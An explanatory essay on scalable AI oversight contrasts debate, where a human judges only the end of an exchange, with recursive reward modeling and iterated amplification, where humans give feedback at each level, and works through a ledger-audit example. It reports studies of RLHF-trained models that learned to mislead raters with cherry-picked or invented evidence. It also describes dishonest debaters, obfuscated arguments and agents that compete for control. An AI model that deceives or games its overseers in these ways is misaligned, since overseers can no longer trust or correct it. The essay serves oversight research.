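# Where Humans Judge in AI Oversight: Only at the End of a Debate, or at Every Level of a Hierarchy

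## Human judgment when AI systems help to check AI systems

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and catching mistaken or harmful behavior before it spreads. It currently depends, ultimately, on people who read an answer, a program or a plan and decide whether it is good. Developers also use these decisions to train the systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method, people rate a sample of a system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the system against the reward model, which can score far more outputs than people could read.

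The method assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. Where the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. But people cannot judge some results without help. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem appear too late. Length alone can also be an obstacle, because someone has to read a whole novel to grade it.

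People can go on rating such work, and their ratings will still train a system. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave some raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. These raters could see which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than most people can read in three minutes. Other raters, students of computer science and electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program worked.

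RLHF hardly made the models more accurate, yet human approval of their output rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups. In one set-up, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate in that set-up rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. This behavior was an unintended result of ordinary training on a reward that tracked human approval.

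The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and much of the difficulty came from the time limit, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who read without one. The experiment therefore shows more about what happens when people have little time than about what they cannot judge at all.

A larger and more recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), examines which mistakes people catch. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual claims, plans made by AI agents and transcripts that might contain deception. Committees of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of the items, close to the 65.3% that Anthropic's model Sonnet reached. But they were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, which are the ones where human oversight is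 needed. AI help did not solve this by itself. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, committee accuracy on these items was only 20.6%. The comparison is observational, but it suggests that the wrong kind of help leads people to share the model's errors. The study used tasks that models find hard, so its percentages do not apply to everyday work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain the problem more generally in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can easily recognize a picture of a bus even if they can't specify what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed, and training on approval removes the mistakes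 that raters notice but leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where review is weakest, and adding more raters with the same blind spots will not find them.

### Scalable oversight and split tasks

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate reliably without help, usually from other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight, which concerns a shortage of human hours. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, which concerns a shortage of human competence. A method may relieve one shortage without relieving the other. So far the field consists mostly of proposals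 and experiments. As of October 2026, no frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models, had been documented using these protocols in production.

Many of the proposals begin by splitting the task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this with whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A simple algorithm cut each book into passages. A model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

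The result is a decomposition tree, in which a task is split into subtasks, which are split again until each piece is small enough for a person to judge. These final pieces are called leaves. The tree's depth is the number of successive splits from the original task to the leaves. Novels of hundreds of thousands of words needed a depth of three. When the original task is to judge a claim, the pieces are subclaims, which are smaller claims that the larger one depends on and that an opponent can challenge separately.

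*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. If each split yields *q* pieces and the depth is *d*, the tree has *q*ᵈ leaves, so each added level multiplies the number of leaves by *q*. The tree also needs a rule for combining the answers to the pieces, such as a majority vote or a requirement that every piece be true. Li and colleagues require that, under any such rule, correct answers to the pieces always yield the correct answer to the whole. This requirement is easy to meet in arithmetic but much harder elsewhere.

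### One verdict at the end, or feedback at every level

In the end-anchored role, the human gives one verdict, after the AI systems finish their exchange. The main example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge picks the winner. The debaters may work down through many levels of subclaims, but the human judges only the finished exchange. Training involves many debates, with one verdict for each.

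In the level-anchored role, the human gives feedback at every level of a hierarchy. Recursive reward modeling works this way. It trains a series of agents, each of which helps the human evaluate the next. Iterated amplification does too. In it, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions by splitting them up and consulting copies of that model. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which the user "plugs into every part of the hierarchy" by teaching employees how to do their jobs, teaching managers how to evaluate the employees, and giving the chief executive instructions. "End-anchored" and "level-anchored" are descriptive labels, not established terms in the field.

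People can give feedback at every level of a hierarchy without judging every item. A reward model is partly meant to let people skip most items, which Leike and colleagues count among its advantages. Once Wu and colleagues' model could handle whole books, they picked a random level of the tree, then a random task from that level, and had a person label it. The single summary at the top of a tree therefore got far more attention than any one passage at the bottom. In the early rounds, they had collected labels only on the opening passages of each book, and they moved up when those summaries looked reasonable, so people gave feedback at every level only in the later phase. Debate can also reduce how much people have to judge, since Irving and colleagues expect a trained model to judge most debates in the human's place.

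The two roles require different skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making autonomous AI systems reliable, states that debate has a person weigh competing explanations, while recursive reward modeling delegates parts of the judgment to learned evaluators. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support ranking such methods for agents in production.

### The ledgers of one firm

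Suppose an AI system reports a firm's profit for the year. The firm has 4 regions, each region has 4 offices, and each office keeps 4 ledgers. An office's profit is the sum of its ledgers, a region's is the sum of its offices, and the firm's is the sum of its regions. This forms a tree of depth three, with 64 ledgers at the bottom and 21 sums above them (16 for the offices, 4 for the regions and 1 for the firm). A person can check one ledger against its receipts but doesn't have time to check all 64. If one ledger figure is false, the reported profit will be wrong even though every sum is added correctly.

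Under the end-anchored arrangement, a second AI system disputes the profit. The first system states the four regional totals, and its opponent names the one it disputes. They do the same with that region's four office totals, and then with the chosen office's four ledger figures. The human then checks that the three sums along this path add up, opens the disputed ledger but none of the other 63, and decides which system was right. Under the level-anchored arrangement, the human starts at the bottom and rates a few reported ledger figures against their receipts, and those ratings train an assistant to check ledgers. The human uses that assistant's findings to rate some of the office totals, which trains an assistant for offices, and so on through the regions to the firm. A human who rated four ledgers, four office totals, two regional totals and the final figure would have judged 11 of the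 85 items, with at least one from each level.

Neither human has checked the accounts in the ordinary sense. If the level-anchored human picks four ledgers at random, the false one is among them only 1 time in 16, so catching it depends largely on whether the assistants have learned to recognize a false ledger. The end-anchored human will see the false ledger only if the opponent points to it. The debate follows a pattern from Irving and colleagues, who imagined one debater stating how many primes lie below a very large number. The other debater keeps pointing to the half of the range where the count is false, until the judge has a single number to test.

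Profit is an easy example because a ledger either matches its receipts or does not, and adding up correct parts gives a correct whole. It is harder to judge whether the firm is well run. That question can be split along the same tree, by asking whether each region, each office, and the part of the business behind each ledger is well run. But a person who looks closely at one small part may still not know the answer, and two experienced people may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues object that current oversight schemes assume a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly. They think splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open whether this is true of the research tasks that concern them.

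The parts of this question do not simply add up. One badly run office may matter little in a sound firm, or it may be where the fraud is. The answers can also depend on one another. If each of the four regional assessments has a 10% chance of being badly mistaken, and the mistakes are independent, all four are wrong together once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). If all four rest on the same flattering staff survey from head office, and only the survey can mislead them, they are wrong together once in 10 cases. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with ten research papers that share an unnoticed assumption, and they argue that existing schemes, including debate and recursive reward modeling, have no satisfactory way to recombine such parts.

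Both humans face this difficulty, but at different points. At the end of a debate about the firm, the human might learn that the northern region loses a third of its staff every year, and would have to decide how much that matters to the whole firm. In the level-anchored role, the human makes this kind of decision at each of the 21 places where parts combine, or at a sample of them, usually about a smaller part of the firm.

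Real tasks may need much deeper trees. Three more splits would give the firm 4,096 ledgers, and one person could not plausibly sample most of them. Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation with each added level and to rely more on other agents. Some saving of human time is unavoidable because, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) points out, it is typically one of the most expensive resources in oversight. For Wu and colleagues, having people read each book in full would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. The deciding questions are therefore which arrangement keeps the outcome dependent on human judgment as depth grows, and how much human time each requires.

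## Judging a debate only once it has ended

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question, such as whether to interview a job candidate whose résumé they can read. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the question, both answers and all the statements, and decides who won. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

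Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one, competing over who supports it better, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The judge can also penalize a debater whom the other has shown to be misleading, even if the original question remains unresolved. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The verdicts serve as a training signal, and a trained system can answer questions without holding a debate.

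### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a human deciding at this point would choose it. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the human's mind. It doesn't stop when the human feels sure, because this human could already have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska.

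A complete answer would cover the beaches, the time of year, Alaska's mild summers, Hawaii and much else. These points and the possible replies to them form a tree too large for anyone to read, so the debate follows a single path through it. Two rules keep it on that path. First, a debater who changes to a new line of argument loses, so Alice could not have answered the suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii. Second, a debater has to refute only one of the opponent's points. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, debaters lose credit for any argument they leave unanswered.

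Irving and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find this second rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece proves little. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it.

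The judge can infer something about the whole tree from a single path only if a capable opponent chose that path. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. One debater has a tree of supporting claims, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a good searcher ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be fairly confident that the tree has no flaws. If the searcher is careless, the judge learns only that this one leaf is sound. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is still evidence about which opening was better.

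Because the debaters select which options the human compares, debate needs few human judgments even when there are many options. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the human can compare any two. Alice names one, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the human compares them. Alice can win only by naming the best of the 1,000. In iterated amplification, by contrast, the number of levels must grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so 1,000 destinations require about ten levels if each step compares two.

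### How the last verdict reaches the first answer

The human's final verdict determines which opening answer is worth choosing, even though the human never judges the opening answers separately. Suppose the four statements above are the only arguments available in the holiday debate. Once Bob has mentioned the expedited service, the judge will prefer Bali, so Alice's passport objection loses. Because she has no other objection to Bali, she also loses by opening with Alaska. A debater who foresees this will open with Bali.

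If no expedited service exists, however, Bob has no reply to the passport objection, so Bali fails and Alaska becomes the better opening. The best first answer thus depends on a fact that would come up only in the fourth statement. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. They start from the verdict at each possible ending, work out which final statement the last speaker would choose, then what the previous speaker would choose in anticipation, and so on back to the first answer.

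Real debaters can't search every possible ending, so they learn from many verdicts which kinds of argument tend to win, much as a Go program learns better openings even though it is rewarded only for the final score. The method therefore depends on whether debaters can predict the judge, and whether the judge is right about arguments that both sides have pursued to the end. The judge doesn't have to be right halfway through. Irving and colleagues do suggest asking for the judge's opinion at intermediate points to test whether the debate is settling the question, which it hasn't done if each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end.

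### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues wanted to find out how much a judge of limited ability could settle in this way, so they replaced the human with an algorithm, *H*, which reads a question and some statements and outputs true or false. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation.

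Alone, *H* can answer a question *q* only if the answer is easy to compute. These questions make up the class P. If Alice may supply a piece of evidence *x*, *H* only has to check it. The answer is yes when

∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*)

which reads "there exists an *x* that *H* accepts." These questions form the class NP, and a completed crossword is a familiar comparison, since filling in the grid is much harder than checking it. Adding a reply *y* from Bob gives

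∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

where ∀ means "for every." Alice wins if some statement *x* leads *H* to accept no matter what Bob replies. Further turns extend the pattern:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Alice needs one good statement at each ∃, and that statement has to hold up against every reply at each ∀. Evaluating the formula from right to left uses the same backward reasoning as the holiday example.

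Each added turn gives a class of problems at least as large as the one before. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The main theorem of the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play yields the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to rewrite every PSPACE problem as a formula of this shape. The *H* in the formula then serves as the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that Chandra and colleagues had studied much the same question in 1981 under different terminology.

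PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. A judge with modest resources could in principle supervise systems that solve such problems. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes.

The theorem also leaves out learning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) restate the guarantee as the claim that the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct, but they object that training may not find that strategy. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after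 a fixed number of mistakes. The theorem therefore describes what a verdict could enforce between ideal players, but not how many verdicts real players would need.

### Counting primes and profits

A judge can test a claim without being able to work out the answer. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a small example using prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the debater splits the nine into five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is right, but there are only four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), so the honest debater disputes the first. The dishonest debater then has to split the five, and claims two primes from 6 to 10, where there is only one.

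Barnes and colleagues let the judge decide at this point, but under the 2018 paper's rule the debate continues down to a single number. The dishonest debater might claim that there is one prime in 6–7, which is true, and one in 8–10, which is false. The next splits could narrow the false claim to 9–10 and then to 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and the honest debater wins. Over the whole debate, the judge has checked five additions and whether one number is prime.

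The work saved grows quickly with the size of the range. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 bits (binary digits), but about 100 halvings narrow that range to a single number. If a debater's total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. The honest debater chooses a false half at every split. A debater who starts with the true total can give the true count for every range, so the opponent has no false count to choose.

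The dispute over the firm's profit works the same way, except that each level has four branches instead of the prime count's two. Suppose Alice reports a profit of 10.0 million, but the receipts add up to 9.7 million because one of the 64 ledgers overstates its figure by 0.3 million. Alice gives the four regional totals as 2.6, 2.4, 2.9 and 2.1. They add up to 10.0, and Bob disputes the 2.9. Alice divides it among that region's offices as 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, and Bob disputes the 0.8. Alice gives that office's ledgers as 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and Bob disputes the 0.4. The judge opens that ledger, finds receipts for 0.1 and rules for Bob.

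If Alice had given the true figure of 2.6 for the disputed region and left the others alone, the regions would have added up to 9.7 and the judge would have noticed the mismatch. Moving the extra 0.3 million to another region would only have changed Bob's path. Since every version of the false report loses to a good opponent, Alice does best to report 9.7 at the start. Written as a formula, this debate has six alternating parts: there exist regional figures such that, for every region Bob picks, there exist office figures such that, for every office he picks, there exist ledger figures such that every ledger he picks matches its receipts. The sums must also agree at each level.

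Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that they don't know whether it gives the right result in general.

### What the judge reads

In the 2018 game, the judge reads the whole transcript after the exchange ends, though people sometimes describe the judge as seeing only the last disputed point. In the dispute over profits, the transcript contains the original claim, twelve further figures and Bob's three choices.

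A debate transcript may be too long for a person to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this limit doesn't weaken the judge, and the PSPACE result still holds as long as the statements aren't too long. An amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move obeys the rules and then looking at the final score. In the profit debate, the judge can likewise check each sum separately and forget it before checking the next. But Irving and colleagues think people restricted this way may be weaker judges or make more errors.

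Irving and colleagues' example of a mathematical proof is more demanding. Two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice has said that a certain lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The argument narrows to one inference, and the judge doesn't know the terms in it but can see that it follows from earlier statements both debaters accept. Alice can't now dispute those statements, because a mistake in them would contradict her claim about where the first mistake is. The judge relies on Alice's commitment to that claim without understanding the mathematics. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they leave open whether people can judge reliably in this way.

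Later designs give the human less to judge. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI introduced explicit recursion in 2019, after dishonest debaters kept evading questions in informal debates. Both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or challenge each objection, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge may read earlier rounds to understand the final claims, but judges only the final round.

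Taking a claim out of its context can make it ambiguous. In the example about prime numbers, "between 5 and 10" might or might not include 5, and a dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning suited the current challenge. Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, without access to the later arguments. The judge sees the answers only if a debater quotes them. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger complexity class, NEXP.

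*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as typically recursive, with humans judging only the final sub-problem. In a software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step, then to a library the step calls, and finally to which version of that library is installed. The human can look up the version without reading the rest of the change.

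A verdict can formally cover the full transcript while requiring only a few human judgments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) define a verifier, a procedure that runs after the last round with access to every message. It consults a human on only a fixed number of points, however long the disputed computation is. If the model being trained drafts contracts, for instance, a rater would see a few sentences from each one. The debaters, however, must write out a complete argument that people could have checked in full. *Debate is efficient with your time* finds that a judge can reach a verdict with a number of queries to the transcript proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of the problem.

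In Li and colleagues' protocol, the human sees only the final subclaim. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. She loses at once unless a simple combining rule, fixed before the debate, turns these answers into her answer to the larger claim. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the combining rule, and the process repeats until the human judges the last one. Applying the rule checks that the steps fit together, which the judge of the 2018 game did by reading, but people must still be able to see that the rule is sound.

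With random choice, Bob does not need to know where the mistake is. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. A random pick from her two thirds therefore finds a wrongly counted paper at least a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3). If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob can win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive to error. The chances multiply across levels. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a false answer, so the protocol needs many runs.

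For the firm's accounts, this would be no better than opening one of the 64 ledgers at random. The human in the earlier debate could decide it by checking one ledger because Bob knew which one was false. In recursive debate, the opponent doesn't always know where the flaw is. The newer protocols exist mainly because of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate.

### Scoring every pair of statements

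A human who judges a debate only after it has ended can still give feedback on every step. Irving and colleagues describe a variant in which a new pair of agents makes the statements at each step. The judge reads the whole debate and decides which agent won each step. The agent speaking for Alice's side at step seven has no reason to defend a lie told at step two, because its reward depends only on its own step.

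They expected this to be harder for the judge. An amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go, but may not know which moves were mistakes even after seeing the whole game. The accounts present the same problem. If Bob's path ends at a ledger that matches its receipts, he has lost, but the judge can't tell whether he should have picked a different region, office or ledger. To score each choice, the judge would have to investigate branches that the debate had skipped.

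Training would also be harder, because finding an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) is computationally more difficult with more than two players, and the most impressive results from training systems against each other had come from two-player zero-sum games. Irving and colleagues still thought the variant might be stronger if someone solved these problems. It can reproduce any ordinary debate by giving every agent on Alice's side the same score, and they knew of no natural way for ordinary debate to reproduce the variant. They also noted that designers can move debate toward amplification's step-by-step feedback, or amplification toward debate's single verdict.

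### The assumption that refuting is easier

Debate depends on a premise that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that at equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that training can come close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. The premise doesn't follow from the rules of the game. In the prime example, the honest debater can refute the false total only if it knows which half is wrong, and the theorem guarantees that it knows by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues treat whether the premise holds in each setting as an empirical question.

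"AI safety via debate" reports one small test of debate, with a machine as the judge. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which had to choose between the true digit and a false one. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

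Much of this advantage came from making the liar name a false digit in advance. When the liar could adapt the lie during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rules also barred both sides from misreporting a pixel, so a liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which true evidence to show. In a verbal debate, a debater can also invent evidence, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to expose it.

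## Placing human feedback at every level of a hierarchy

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018. In this method, the human relies on an AI assistant whose work they have already rated, instead of on an opponent as in debate.

The method builds on ordinary reward modeling, as in RLHF. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model if the agent learns to exploit it. The user doesn't need to know which of the agent's actions produced a good outcome, because the learning algorithm has to identify them.

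### Each agent helps to evaluate the next

The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task whose results a person can judge alone. In each later step *k*, the user trains agent Aₖ, and the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps evaluate what Aₖ produces. Aₖ₋₁ might summarize a large amount of data, look up background information, interpret the internal workings of Aₖ, or solve a smaller problem set by the user. The user then rates the outcome.

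This hierarchy splits up the evaluation of a task, while the agent can still do the task in any way. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate a novel, the user would have to read all of it, and training requires many ratings. An assistant could summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. Most educated people could do these jobs, so a person can also rate an assistant's work on them.

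The user therefore rates the plot summary, which trains the assistant, and uses that summary to rate the novel, which trains the novelist. If the user didn't rate the summary, the assistant could leave out a contradiction, and the user might then reward an incoherent book. But to rate the summary well, the user has to know something about the book's contents, either from reading parts of it or from other assistants, as in Wu and colleagues' tree of book summaries.

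Leike and colleagues compare the hierarchy to a company. Managers, with help from other teams, evaluate the people who report to them and raise or lower their salaries. The managers are in turn answerable for how their teams perform, and so on up to the chief executive. The user has a part at every level. If everyone is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate quickly.

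A hierarchy of agents could also develop something like a company's office politics. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that the agents might each value the final output differently and so could compete for control of it, which would make the hierarchy less safe and less useful.

As *k* increases and the user's share of the evaluation shrinks, Leike and colleagues expect the user's feedback to become more abstract or less detailed. Someone training the novelist's assistants might begin by correcting individual plot summaries and later say only whether a finished novel is worth reading. The user leaves the remaining details to automated systems only after coming to trust them.

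### The induction argument and its premises

Leike and colleagues justify this trust by analogy with mathematical induction. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any whole number from 1 upward, it is also true of the next, so it is true of all of them. Here, the statement is that agent Aₖ acts as the user intends. They argue that if reward modeling produces aligned agents, and if errors don't build up without limit from one agent to the next, the whole hierarchy is aligned. The argument also requires that evaluating is easier than producing and that the evaluation leaves nothing out, which they discuss separately.

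**A trustworthy first agent.** The user can judge A₁'s results unaided, but A₁ will be trustworthy only if a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately from ratings. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can learn what others want, and because machine learning already handles concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture look like a cat. They also show that if acceptable behavior is possible, a suitable reward function must exist, namely one that gives a reward only when everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. They acknowledge that this doesn't show a model could learn that function from a practical number of ratings. Every later agent also depends on a reward model learning the user's intentions accurately from ratings.

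**Evaluation must be easier than production.** The assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate, or training the assistant would be as difficult as the original problem. Leike and colleagues note that evaluation isn't easier for yes-or-no questions, since checking whether "yes" is correct can be as hard as answering the question. They propose asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. To support the premise that evaluation is easier than production, they also cite the widespread belief among computer scientists that P and NP are different.

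In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging becomes easier at each level. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees. Some answered exam questions. Others saw two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people compared two critiques, and at the level after that, two critiques of critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and finally 93.8%. On English reading questions, it rose from 49.1% to 67.2%.

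Part of this gain came from extra human effort, since a verdict at the third level of critique takes about seven times the effort of a single answer. When the researchers put the same effort into majority votes among second-level critiques, they got 91.2% in mathematics and 63.0% in English. The third level's advantage was then only about three or four percentage points.

The results were less regular when people judged AI output. On an English test that was too hard for most of them, participants scored 34.4% alone, 59.4% when judging a small model's answers, 67.2% when judging its critiques and 64.1% when judging its critiques of critiques. The last figure was slightly below the 64.8% achieved by the model's own second-level critiques. With a larger model's mathematics, human accuracy was 43.8% alone, then 68.8%, 70.3% and 65.6% at the same three levels. The drops at the last level are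 small, and nobody trained an agent on the verdicts. Still, the experiment supports the premise better for one or two levels than for a hierarchy of arbitrary depth.

The user and the assistants have to break the evaluation into parts that together cover every aspect of the outcome that matters. If they check a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose but not whether it copies another book, the training gives the agent writing it no reason to avoid copying. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent might push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose a breakdown and another look for what it leaves out. This would help if noticing an omission is easier than drawing up a complete list, but the user would then depend on the second agent to notice it. They also suggest judging a breakdown by its real-world results, which may take years to appear.

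In mathematical induction, each step passes on an exactly true statement, but a trained agent is at best approximately aligned. If each agent made twice as many mistakes as the one before, the eleventh would make about 1,000 times as many as the first (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate this way or training can dampen them. They propose using several agents at each level, or training agents to look for and counteract mistakes, but they don't show that either would be enough.

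Leike and colleagues present recursive reward modeling as a research direction whose success is not guaranteed. Hubinger imagines unrolling the training process into a complete tree, with perfect training at every step, and calls it "a very open question" whether even that tree would be aligned. The tree contains both humans and models shaped by reward modeling, and those models might have learned to deceive. A tree made up only of humans consulting other humans, which iterated amplification tries to approximate, is easier to reason about.

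### Learning to split questions and combine answers

In iterated amplification, the human demonstrates how to divide a problem instead of rating an outcome. Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples are in Denmark. A person might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. If the answers were 6 million people, two pineapples each and two weeks, the person would multiply them (6,000,000 × 2 × 2/52) and estimate about 460,000. Each of these questions could be split further.

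Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. They call the human expert *H* and the model *X*. Amplifyᴴ(*X*) is the combined system in which *H* chooses the subquestions, copies of *X* answer them, and *H* uses those answers to decide on a final one. *X* then learns to predict what the combined system would answer. Because people's time is limited, another model, *H*′, learns to imitate the human's part. Four processes run in parallel:

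1. *H* answers a sample of questions with help from *X*, and the system records each subquestion that *H* asks and each final answer.
2. *H*′ learns from these records to predict what *H* would ask and how *H* would combine the answers.
3. *H*′ takes the place of *H* on many more questions, still with help from *X*.
4. *X* learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

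At first, *X* answers at random and can't help *H*. But *H* can answer some questions alone, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then split slightly harder questions into ones that *X* can already answer, and *X* learns to answer the harder questions too. At every stage, *H* working with several copies of *X* does a little better than *X* alone, so *X* can learn from their combined answers. If all goes well, *X* ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of *H*.

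The human is needed because nothing else defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues consider choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. *H* could ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. To combine the answers, *H* has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh present costs against distant ones. These are value judgments, and *X* is supposed to learn them along with the facts. Waiting to see how real transit systems turn out instead would delay each new piece of data by about ten years.

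The method assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of *X* to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than managing a team of people. The collaboration can be very inefficient, since ten copies that together do only 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another. The researchers expect none of the conflicting interests found in human organizations, because each copy is trained only to answer its question.

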